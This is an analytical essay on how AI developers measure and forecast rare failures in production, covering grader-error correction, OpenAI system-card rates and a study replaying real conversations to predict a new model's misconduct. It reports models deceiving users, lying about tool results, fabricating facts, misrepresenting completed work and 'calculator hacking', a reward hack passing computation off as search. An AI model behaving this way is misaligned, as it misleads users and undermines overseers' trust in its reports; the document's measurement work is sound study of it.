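If an evaluator knows how often her grader errs, she can correct the measured rate. Let *π* be the true failure rate, *r* the grader's recall and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of sound answers it wrongly flags. The grader flags a share *r* of the failures and a share *f* of everything else, so the flagged rate *φ* is

$$\varphi = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

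Solving for *π* gives

$$\pi=\frac{\varphi-f}{r-f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose that 250 of every 100,000 answers conceal uncertainty, and that the grader has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 200 of the failures and wrongly flags about 100 of the 99,750 sound answers, so about a third of its 300 or so flags are wrong. The correction gives (0.003 − 0.001)/(0.8 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0025, which is the true rate of 250 per 100,000.

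Now suppose the developer trains a new model that conceals uncertainty half as often:

| Per 100,000 answers | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 250 | 125 |
| Failures the grader catches | 200 | 100 |
| Sound answers it wrongly flags | 100 | 100 |
| Total flags | 300 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 50% |

The true rate has halved, but the flagged rate has fallen by only a third. If the developer eliminated the failure, the grader would still flag about 100 answers per 100,000.

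When failures are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate greatly changes the estimated number of true failures. With 300 flags per 100,000 and 80% recall, a false-positive rate of 0.05% would imply about 313 true failures, and a rate of 0.15% would imply about 188. Recall matters less: with the false-positive rate at 0.1%, changing recall from 70% to 90% moves the estimate only from 286 to 222.

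An evaluator would need reliable human labels for about 15,000 sound answers to narrow the estimate of the grader's false-positive rate to between 0.05% and 0.15%. Without those labels, a larger sample of production traffic doesn't help much, because at 700,000 turns random sampling error adds only about ±16 per 100,000 to the corrected estimate, far less than the uncertainty about the grader.

As long as the grader is more likely to flag a failure than a sound answer, its false-positive rate can't exceed the overall flagged rate. GPT-5.4's flagged rate for concealed uncertainty was 246.8 per 100,000, so the grader wrongly flagged at most about 0.25% of sound answers. For claims of background work, the flagged rate was 8.3 per 100,000, so the grader wrongly flagged at most one sound answer in 12,000. Even with false-positive rates this low, every flag could still be wrong. OpenAI similarly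 warns that its disallowed-content labels may have limited precision for rare behaviors.

The correction also depends heavily on the test set behind OpenAI's figures for its deception monitor. The monitor flagged about 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers. If the precision of 81% holds in production, 1.7% of answers were correctly flagged. Dividing by the recall of 84% gives a true rate of about 2.0%, close to the flagged rate because the misses and false flags almost cancel out.

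But the monitor's precision may be different in production. If 5% of the conversations in OpenAI's test set were deceptive, the two published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 1.0%. Applying that rate to production gives a true deception rate of about 1.3%. If 10% were deceptive, the implied false-positive rate is 2.2%, which is higher than the share of all production answers that the monitor flagged. The test conversations would then have to be harder to judge than ordinary traffic. OpenAI does not report what share of the test conversations were deceptive. Publishing that share or the false-positive rate would let readers correct the production figure properly.

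### What this means for comparing models

If a grader makes errors at the same rates on two models, false flags mostly cancel when one flagged rate is subtracted from the other:

$$\varphi_1-\varphi_2=(r-f)(\pi_1-\pi_2)$$

In the example, the difference in flags is 100 per 100,000. Dividing by 0.799 gives the true difference of 125. The same correction doesn't work for ratios, because false flags inflate both rates and make the models look more alike than they are. This affects studies that report changes as multiples. Williams and colleagues, for example, single out categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. With the grader in the example, a true halving would barely reach that threshold.

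It is more serious if the grader's errors differ between models. Suppose the new model is no more honest than the old one, but its terser reasoning lowers the grader's recall from 80% to 60%. Flags fall from 300 to 250, and the developer wrongly reports an improvement. If recall stays the same but the new model's style raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.15%, flags rise to 350 and the model looks worse. OpenAI suspected a real case of this, in which removing personal details caused more false reports of fabricated facts for one model than for another. Using the same grader on both models doesn't prevent the problem, so the evaluator has to validate the grader separately on each model's answers.

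She can avoid estimating the false-positive rate by having people check the flagged answers. In the example, reviewers would read 300 flags for the old model and 200 for the new one, and confirm 200 and 100. The confirmed counts show the true halving if the grader's recall is the same for both models. Checking that requires looking for missed failures, which is easier if the grader gives ratings rather than only a yes or no. Reviewers can read a sample of the answers rated just below the threshold, where misses should be much more common than among unflagged answers in general. The coding monitor's results suggest that this would work for borderline cases, since the monitor rated nearly all of them at least 2. Reviewers would still need to read some answers from the bottom of the scale to find failures that the grader rated as entirely harmless.

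## Reading the rates that laboratories have published

For the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI used its hallucination grader to compare the new model with older ones on representative ChatGPT prompts. All the models could browse the web:

| Model | Factual claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
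| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (fast version) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

One error rate is the share of claims that contain any error, however minor, and the other is the share of answers that contain a major error. The figures imply that o3 made about 8.8 claims per answer and got about 1.1 of them wrong. GPT-5 Thinking made about 7.5 claims per answer and got about 0.34 wrong, or roughly one error for every three answers. Since only 4.8% of its answers contained a major error, most of its errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few answers.

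These rates apply only with browsing switched on. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 Thinking gave wrong answers 40% of the time without web access. SimpleQA questions differ from what users usually ask, so browsing probably doesn't explain the whole gap between that and 4.8%. Still, the 4.8% is a poor guide to products that use the model without web access, and OpenAI notes that many API requests don't use browsing.

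OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's answers as deceptive, compared with 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's. If the hallucination and deception rates were measured on similar samples, at least 17% of o3's answers contained a major factual error but were not flagged as deceptive.

OpenAI had tried to reduce deception by giving GPT-5 Thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible during training and rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete them. On tests with similar obstacles, deception fell further than it did in production:

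| Setting | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% | 9.7 times |
| Browsing with a broken tool | 61% | 11% | 5.5 times |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 2.8 times |
| Production conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.3 times |

The tests probably resembled the training tasks more closely than ordinary conversations do. The model may also give many deceptive answers in production when it faces no obvious obstacle, for example when it has only partial knowledge of the answer.

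### GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by category

For later models, Williams and colleagues published separate rates for each kind of misconduct. The rates are flags by the GPT-5 Thinking grader per 100,000 assistant turns in the filtered ChatGPT traffic:

| Failure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 322.3 | +20% |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 259.1 | +1% |
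| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 246.8 | +1% |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 | +218% |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 | +220% |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 34.5 | −30% |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 17.6 | −61% |
| Claiming background work | 16.0 | 8.3 | −48% |

Five rates rose, but the increases for concealed uncertainty and misrepresented completion are well within sampling error. Lying about tools rose the most in absolute terms, by about 142 flags per 100,000 turns.

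GPT-5.4 may have become less truthful about its tools, or it may have used them more often. Suppose a model misstates what a tool returned in 1% of the turns where it uses one. If it then uses tools in 20.7% of turns instead of 6.5%, its rate of lying about tools rises from 65 to 207 per 100,000 turns, even though it is just as accurate each time it uses a tool. Calculator hacking also requires a tool, and its rate rose by almost exactly the same factor. That is consistent with heavier tool use but doesn't establish it. A rate per tool-using turn would help settle the question.

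The increase in fabricated facts is too large to be sampling error, but it could come from the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the grader for this category has lower precision. If it wrongly flagged an extra 0.05% of GPT-5.4's turns, those errors would account for nearly all of the increase.

Because of a copying error, Williams and colleagues had registered the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000. They discovered during their analysis that it should have been 267.7. The wrong figure would have made fabrication appear to more than quadruple, a much larger increase than the real one.

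### Why the category rates do not add up to a total

The eight rates for GPT-5.4 sum to 1,130.6 per 100,000 turns, or about 1.13%. One turn can carry several labels, as a turn with an invented search result might, so the sum is only an upper limit on the share of turns that the graders flagged.

Between 0.32% and 1.13% of GPT-5.4's turns have at least one flag. The lower limit is the rate of the most common failure, since all the other flags could fall on the same turns. The upper limit is the sum of all the rates, which assumes that no turn has more than one flag. If the flags were independent, only about 5 turns per 100,000 would have more than one, and the true share would be very close to the upper limit. They are unlikely to be independent, because a failed search can easily lead to several kinds of misconduct in the same answer.

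Sums can also mislead when comparing models. The total for GPT-5.2 is 953.7, so the number of labels rose by 19% with GPT-5.4. The number of bad answers may have risen by less. If many of the new lies about tools occurred in answers that already contained fabricated facts, they added labels without adding flagged turns. An evaluator can avoid this by counting each flagged turn once and publishing that figure alongside the category rates.

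### How 2% and 0.25% can both be right

OpenAI's rate of 2.1% for deception in GPT-5 Thinking can be consistent with the rate of about 0.25% for concealed uncertainty in GPT-5.4, mainly because concealed uncertainty is only one kind of deception. A model could conceal uncertainty in 0.25% of answers and deceive users in other ways in another 1.85%.

We can make a closer comparison for GPT-5.2, because OpenAI measured its overall deception rate and Williams and colleagues measured its rates by category. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time, significantly less often than GPT-5.1 and slightly less often than GPT-5. The traffic came from A/B tests before release, in which some users received the new model while others kept the old one.

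The eight category rates for GPT-5.2 sum to 0.95%. Even if no turn carried two labels, at least 40% of the deception rate must come from something outside these categories.

Part of the gap may come from different definitions of deception. OpenAI's monitors also looked for invented citations and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. The separate category prompts may have missed some of these cases. The traffic also differed. Williams and colleagues sampled seven weeks of use after release and left out conversations with attachments. False flags could account for the whole gap if the monitors wrongly flagged about 0.65% of answers. The published figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

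Rates of factual error are higher still. According to Aigazine, a news site that reported on the GPT-5.2 system card, 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers contained at least one major error. The published figures for this one model therefore span a wide range:

| What the figure counts for GPT-5.2 Thinking | Share of answers | Grader | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major factual errors | 5.8% | Model with web access | Prompts representative of ChatGPT use |
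| Deception of any kind | 1.6% | Chain-of-thought monitors | A/B tests before release |
| Any of the eight failures | 0.27% to 0.95% | GPT-5 Thinking, with a prompt for each category | Filtered ChatGPT traffic after release |
| Fabricated facts | 0.27% | GPT-5 Thinking | Filtered ChatGPT traffic after release |
| Concealed uncertainty | 0.24% | GPT-5 Thinking | Filtered ChatGPT traffic after release |

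The 5.8% figure is more useful for deciding how often to double-check an answer, and the rate of fabricated facts is more useful to a developer who wants to know how often the model contradicts its own reasoning. If the samples were similar and every fabricated fact was also a major error, fabrication would account for only about one in 22 of the answers with major errors. In the others, the grader found no sign that the model knew it was wrong. Training a model to report its reasoning honestly would therefore not fix most of its factual errors.

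### When a new measurement breaks the series

It would be useful to follow one failure rate from model to model over several years. OpenAI's hallucination figures show why this is difficult, because GPT-5 Thinking itself has two sets of results:

| GPT-5 Thinking | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 report, August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.2 report, December 2025, as given by Aigazine | 1.1% | 7.3% |

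The error rate per claim has fallen to about a quarter of what it was, while the rate per answer has risen by half. OpenAI takes its comparison figures from the latest versions of older models, so the model itself may have changed, but that is unlikely to explain both shifts. The grading or the prompts probably changed. For instance, a grader that splits each answer into smaller, more numerous claims would tend to find a lower share of them wrong. If it also treated more errors as major, the rate per answer would rise.

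A reader who combined the two reports into one series could reach opposite conclusions, depending on the measure. GPT-5 Thinking made major errors in 4.8% of answers in the August report, and GPT-5.2 made them in 5.8% in the December report, which would suggest that accuracy declined. But the error rate per claim went from 4.5% to 0.8%, which would suggest a more than fivefold improvement.

Comparisons within the December report are safer. Aigazine gives the rates of answers with major errors as 7.3% for GPT-5, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2, and describes a drop in hallucinations of roughly 30 to 40%. That is about right for the drop from GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5, and the drop from GPT-5 is only 21%. OpenAI made the more modest claim that GPT-5.2 performed on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

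The scores on challenging prompts have the same problem. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate and 0.822 on harassment. By July it had merged the two categories, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.000 on the merged category. The model's self-harm score fell from 0.959 to 0.917 over the same period, which doubled its reported failure rate. Neither change is good evidence that the model itself had become safer or more dangerous in three months.

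Running the new grader on the older model's saved answers makes the rates in the series comparable again only if the grader is the only thing that changed. If the prompts changed too, the developer needs new answers from both models to the same prompts.

### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported hallucination results on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It measures how often a model makes any error in these conversations and, since GPT-5.6, how often the model repeats the error the user flagged. OpenAI expects these rates to be much higher than error rates in production and warns against treating them as production rates.

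GPT-5.5's answers were only slightly less likely than GPT-5.4's to contain an error. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but was significantly less likely to repeat errors that had been flagged. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, especially at settings that allow very little reasoning.

Selecting conversations in this way can favour newer models. Suppose an old and a new model each answer 5% of questions wrongly, and their errors are unrelated. If the test contains only questions that the old model got wrong, the old model starts with a failure rate of 100% and the new one with about 5%, although they are equally accurate overall. In practice the effect would be smaller, because both models are likely to struggle with the same obscure subjects and the old model may answer correctly on a second attempt. The comparison would not have this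 bias if all the flagged answers came from a third, older model, but OpenAI says only that they came from its "prior models".

In addition, users can flag only the errors they notice. A user may spot a wrong answer about a country's capital at once, but accept a false answer about an unfamiliar tax rule and act on it. A model could therefore improve on flagged conversations without making fewer of the errors that are hardest for users to catch.

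OpenAI continued to estimate misconduct on representative ChatGPT prompts. For GPT-5.5, it found a mix of higher and lower rates than for GPT-5.4, including the increase in fabricated facts that de-identification may have inflated. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% less misrepresentation of completed work than for GPT-5.5, and it saw no calculator hacking. These are forecasts from replayed conversations. OpenAI also used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would show a significant change by chance.

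OpenAI has compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in tests designed to provoke deception. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol misrepresented its work in coding tasks four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI selected coding tasks that were likely to elicit dishonesty, and it ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage deception. GPT-5 Thinking's deception rate fell 5.5-fold on the broken-tool test but only 2.3-fold in production, so users of Astra may well see much less than a tenfold improvement. This series stops at GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI has also published a system card for GPT-6.2.

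### Comparing laboratories

All the production rates above describe OpenAI's models, so they can't show whether another company's models are more truthful. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes separate evaluations of factual hallucinations and hallucinations about the input. It also covers whether the model resists false premises and pressure to give in. According to the summary, Mythos Preview did better than any other Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. A reader can't convert that ranking among Claude models into a number of false answers per 100,000.

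Anthropic has also studied disempowerment in real Claude conversations, where the concern is that relying on the model could weaken a person's judgement. This failure differs from those in OpenAI's figures. A chatbot could encourage someone to hand over every personal decision without stating anything false, or invent a date in a history answer without affecting the user's independence. A disempowerment rate therefore cannot substitute for a fabrication rate, even if both come from real traffic.

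The comparison does not cover Google, Meta or xAI, but that does not mean they publish no figures.

Even if every company published a hallucination rate, readers would need to check the units before comparing the rates. OpenAI's figures for o3 show errors in 12.7% of claims and major errors in 22.0% of answers. If one company reported the first figure and another reported the second, the second company's error rate would look almost twice as high for the same model. The companies' users may also ask for different things, so a fair comparison would require both models to answer the same prompts and a single grader validated on both models' answers.

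## Predicting a new model's rates by replaying real conversations

Before releasing a model, a developer has no traffic from it in which to measure failure rates, but does have traffic from the model people are using now. In deployment simulation, the candidate model responds to the opening portions of conversations from that traffic. The developer uses the resulting failure rates as forecasts and can check them against live traffic a few weeks after release.

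### The five steps

Suppose a user asks GPT-5.2 to explain two phone contracts and then asks which one costs less over two years. GPT-5.2 answers, and the user goes on to ask about roaming charges. To predict how GPT-5.4 will behave, Williams and colleagues would handle such a conversation in five steps:

1. They pick a user message at random from the eligible traffic, here the question about cost. They keep the conversation up to and including that message, and delete GPT-5.2's answer and everything after it.
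2. GPT-5.4 answers the question in an environment that resembles the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misconduct that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The researchers add any new failure to their list, fix a grader prompt for each category and run the graders on the replayed answers. The share of flagged answers is the predicted rate.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real GPT-5.4 traffic. They check whether their list missed an important failure, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction and how close the predictions came.

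Williams and colleagues write *r*(5.4→5.2) for the rate at which GPT-5.4 fails when it answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic. They forecast that *r*(5.4), the rate in GPT-5.4's own traffic, will be about the same.

This is an approximation, because the replay covers one answer at a time. In a long conversation, GPT-5.4 has to continue from earlier answers that were all written by GPT-5.2. The replay also can't show how users would have responded to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

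### A forecast registered in advance

Williams and colleagues made forecasts for three releases. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they ran the replays after the real rates existed. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered predictions for 20 categories: eleven kinds of disallowed content, the eight kinds of misconduct towards users, and evaluation awareness, which here means that the model writes in its chain of thought that it is being tested.

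They also registered three hypotheses. The first two were that the replay forecasts would be more accurate than assuming GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 had, and more accurate than estimates based on challenging prompts. The third was that no new kind of misconduct would appear in ChatGPT traffic above a set frequency, which the team derived from its sample size.

The team filed the registration on 6 March 2026 and describes this as before the release, although OpenAI's system card is dated 5 March. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the team checked the forecasts against traffic from 12 to 26 March.

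A more important change came on 20 April, when the team replaced its predictions with new ones from a more realistic version of the simulation. The categories, hypotheses and scoring stayed the same. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the new predictions were blind to the results. However, GPT-5.4 had already been in public use for more than six weeks, and the team could have picked up impressions of its behaviour in other ways.

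After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two errors in what it had registered. One was in the code that turned scores on challenging prompts into estimated rates, and the other was the miscopied GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts. Both had made the simulation look better than it was.

### Scoring a forecast

Most of the study's comparisons use multiplicative error, which is the larger of the predicted and observed rates divided by the smaller. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, predictions of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. This measure suits rare failures because a fivefold increase can matter a great deal even if it adds only four cases per 100,000 turns. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 across all forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

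Because multiplicative error does not lend itself well to statistical tests, Williams and colleagues registered a different score for their hypotheses, the binomial negative log-likelihood. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader flags *K* of *N* turns, the penalty per turn is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\Big]$$

The less likely the observed count was under the forecast, the higher the penalty. On average, a forecaster gets the lowest penalty by stating the true rate, so exaggerating or hedging doesn't help.

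Even a perfect forecast gets some penalty. For rare failures with an observed rate of *q*, the extra penalty for an imperfect forecast is approximately

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}-q+p$$

If the observed rate is 200 per 100,000 turns and the forecast is 100, the extra penalty is about 38.6 per 100,000 turns. If the observed rate is 2 and the forecast is 1, the extra penalty is about 0.386. Both forecasts are half the observed rate, but the penalty is a hundred times larger for the more common failure. The registered tests therefore depend mostly on a few common failures.

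### Three of the twenty forecasts

The three forecasts that affected the overall score most had very different outcomes. The rates are flags per 100,000 turns:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
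| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Lying about tools is the method at its best. The rate tripled with the new model, and the replay predicted this to within 5%.

The replay predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by half, but it rose by 20%. De-identification may have contributed to the error, as OpenAI suspected for GPT-5.5. In live use, GPT-5.4 answered the user's original text, and OpenAI removed personal details afterwards. In the replay, it answered text that already lacked those details, so the grader could have wrongly flagged more responses in one setting than in the other. OpenAI has not established that this caused the error for GPT-5.4.

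Calculator hacking was the worst miss. The replay predicted that it would almost disappear, and it became three times as common.

In the registered score, the simulation received about 60 more penalty points per 100,000 turns than a forecast of no change, across the three categories together. It received about 97 fewer points on lying about tools, but about 100 more on fabricated facts and 57 more on calculator hacking.

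A less conspicuous error was in emotional reliance, the category for answers that encourage harmful dependency on the chatbot. The simulation predicted a rate of 10.6 per 100,000, slightly below GPT-5.2's 12.6, but the observed rate was 32.1. The forecast was too low in 12 of the 20 categories and too high in seven. For disallowed content, it was too low in eight of eleven. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release.

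### Did the simulation beat simpler forecasts?

Williams and colleagues report the two main tests at each stage of the study. In this table, a win means that the simulation had the lower penalty in a category:

| Stage | Wins against assuming no change | *p* | Wins against challenging prompts | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
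| After the corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The *p*-values come from a sign-flip test. If two methods are equally good, the difference between their penalties in each category is as likely to favour one as the other. Nine categories allow 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of these favour the simulation at least as strongly as the corrected result does, so the *p*-value is 24/512, or 0.047.

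The *p*-value of 0.006 came from blind forecasts, but a coding error had weakened the method the simulation was compared with. Williams and colleagues say the 0.047 should not count as confirmatory because, although the comparison was fair, they settled on it after seeing the outcomes. Two categories, sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing, also account for about three-quarters of the total difference in the simulation's favor.

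The simulation's average penalty was slightly worse than the penalty for assuming no change. It had been better in the April analysis, and the reversal is due entirely to correcting the one miscopied rate. Because the result depends so heavily on three categories, the test can't show that the two methods are equally good, but it doesn't support the study's main hypothesis.

Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which makes a prediction of no change hard to beat. The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than that prediction in eight of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that moved less.

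A weakness of that defence is that the first group, by definition, includes only categories where assuming no change is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5, which puts that assumption at a disadvantage. A developer also can't know before release which categories will belong to the group, only which forecasts differ greatly from the old model's rates. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's observed rates by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of them had the right direction. For the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the forecast was a fall but the rate rose.

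### Predicting the direction of change

The simulation did better at predicting whether disallowed content would become more or less common. To make these predictions, Williams and colleagues compared the old and new models' simulated rates. Over the three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, while challenging prompts did so for seven. Across all categories with changes of that size, including misconduct, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

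The opening summary of The Decoder's news report on the study, *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch*, gives the success rate of 12 in 13 as "92 percent of the time". That figure covers only large changes in disallowed content. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and challenging prompts nine times, neither much better than chance.

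Three of the six wrong predictions from challenging prompts concern extremism. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. That is reasonable, because a test that every model passes can't predict an increase. Without extremism, the simulation got nine of ten predictions right and the challenging prompts got seven of ten.

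Even when the simulation got the direction right, it tended to understate increases. Hateful content became 3.3 times as common from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, but the simulated rate rose only by a factor of 1.7. For sexual content involving minors, the actual rate rose by a factor of 3.9 and the simulated rate by 1.5. In all eight cases where a rate of disallowed content rose by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted a smaller rise or, in one case, a fall.

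Some of this is expected, because picking out the largest observed changes also picks out those that chance has exaggerated. Still, a developer who sees a predicted rise of 50% in such a category should allow for the real rate tripling.

### What a correlation of 0.91 means

Across all 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but only the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind.

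The correlation is high partly because some failures are far more common than others. The grader flagged fabricated facts in GPT-5.4's traffic about 150 times as often as evaluation awareness. Any forecast that puts fabrication near the top and extremism near the bottom will correlate well with the observed rates, even if it contains no information about the new model.

For the published GPT-5.4 figures, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the observed rates, compared with about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates used directly as forecasts. The median multiplicative error is about 1.5 for both.

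Correlation is also unaffected by any error that affects all forecasts equally. If every predicted rate were half the true one, the correlation would still be perfect.

Comparing the predicted change from GPT-5.2 with the observed change is more informative, because it removes the differences between categories. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes have a correlation of only about 0.39, or about 0.73 without calculator hacking. Both figures are rough because they rest on at most 20 categories. They are also somewhat inflated, because both changes are measured from the same GPT-5.2 rates, and any chance error in those rates makes the changes look more alike. The replays do seem to contain real information about how GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2, but the very bad forecast for calculator hacking hides much of it in the overall correlation.

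### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay environment differs from the live product, or because the old model's users brought different requests from the new model's. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own traffic. The ratio of the predicted to the observed rate then splits into two parts:

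$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right compares a model's replayed answers with its live answers to the same kind of traffic, so any gap comes from the environment. In the second, the model and environment stay the same and only the prefixes change.

The two errors can offset each other. If the environment halves the rate and the old prefixes raise it by half, the forecast will be 25% too low, while either error alone would put it off by 50%. An accurate forecast, such as the one for lying about tools, therefore does not prove that the environment was realistic.

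The environment caused most of the error in the worst forecasts. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight.

They suspect that the main cause was technical. The replays generated answers through a different pipeline from the one that served live users, a problem they say they have since fixed. Tools pose a harder problem because they depend on the outside world. A web page may have changed since the original conversation, or a search that failed then may work now. If a model misbehaves mainly when a search fails, replaying the conversation with a working search will hide the misbehavior. Simulated tools can reproduce some of these conditions.

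Calculator hacking depends on the model opening its browser. If something made GPT-5.4 less likely to open it in the replay, the failure would have been rarer there even with a perfect grader and perfectly representative conversations. Williams and colleagues attribute the prediction error to the environment in general and do not identify a specific mechanism.

OpenAI considers this good news, because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the prefixes may have mattered little partly because people used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in similar ways. If a new model could book travel and the old one could not, few of the old conversations would include requests to book flights, so replaying them would be a poor way to estimate how often the new model books the wrong one. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that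 the method would still work after such a change.

### How an audit could have caught calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking in which the model does a calculation in its browser and passes it off as a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and had the highest rate of any misconduct in the deployments studied.

Replaying old conversations can expose a failure that the old model never committed. The behaviour was new in GPT-5.1, so it would not have appeared in GPT-5's own traffic, but that traffic did contain the sort of everyday request that triggered it. In a replay, GPT-5.1 answers those requests, and the audit examines its answers, including any tool use.

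Williams and colleagues ran their automated audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and concluded that it would have revealed calculator hacking before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. The test was also retrospective, and the people running it already knew about the calculator hacking. The audit of GPT-5.4's production traffic found no new kind of misconduct, which is consistent with the third hypothesis but is not another example of successful detection.

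An audit doesn't need an accurate rate, but a failure has to appear in enough replayed answers for someone to notice a pattern. At the rate predicted for GPT-5.4, 1.7 per 100,000, a replay of 100,000 conversations would contain about two cases of calculator hacking, compared with about 35 in the same amount of live traffic. If calculator hacking had first emerged in GPT-5.4, the flaw in the environment that made the forecast too low might also have caused the audit to miss it.

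### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI first published forecasts of this kind in its report on GPT-5.4, where it used them mainly to check whether the model would behave much worse. It concluded that the release was unlikely to bring very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behaviour, especially in the most concerning categories. Most rates did stay within a factor of two of GPT-5.2's, but lying about tools and calculator hacking both tripled, and emotional reliance rose by a factor of 2.5.

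The improved simulation made the forecast for harassment less accurate. The report had forecast about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs, the revised forecast in April was 36.5, and the observed rate was 63.4.

In the GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI called the method still experimental and acknowledged "significant biases" in some estimates. It found these by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and comparing the results with live traffic. The commentator thezvi called the findings about ordinary prompts "fully mundane alignment concerns", mostly about the model deceiving users.

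For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI changed how it makes the forecast. Both GPT-5.5 and Sol answered prefixes from GPT-5.5's traffic, and OpenAI compared the two simulated rates. If the environment distorts both by the same factor, the distortion cancels:

$$\frac{b\,r_{\text{new}}}{b\,r_{\text{old}}}=\frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{old}}}$$

Here *b* is the factor by which the environment raises or lowers a rate. Multiplying the simulated ratio by the old model's observed rate gives a forecast of the new model's rate in the usual units.

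The data for GPT-5.4 show how much this might help. The simulated harassment rate fell 3%, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's observed rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of about 54, much closer to the observed 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. For non-violent wrongdoing, the same calculation worsens the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, against an observed rate of 11.4. Across the nine categories for which Williams and colleagues publish both simulated rates, the median error falls from about 1.5 to about 1.25. The cancellation fails if the environment affects the two models differently, for example because one relies more on tools.

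Using this approach, OpenAI predicted that Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 on average. It predicted significant changes in two categories. Sexual content would rise by 40%, from about 50 to 70 per 100,000 turns, and harmful answers to users with delusional or manic beliefs would fall by roughly 40%, from about 30 to 20. OpenAI judged that the increase in sexual content did not materially change the model's overall risk.

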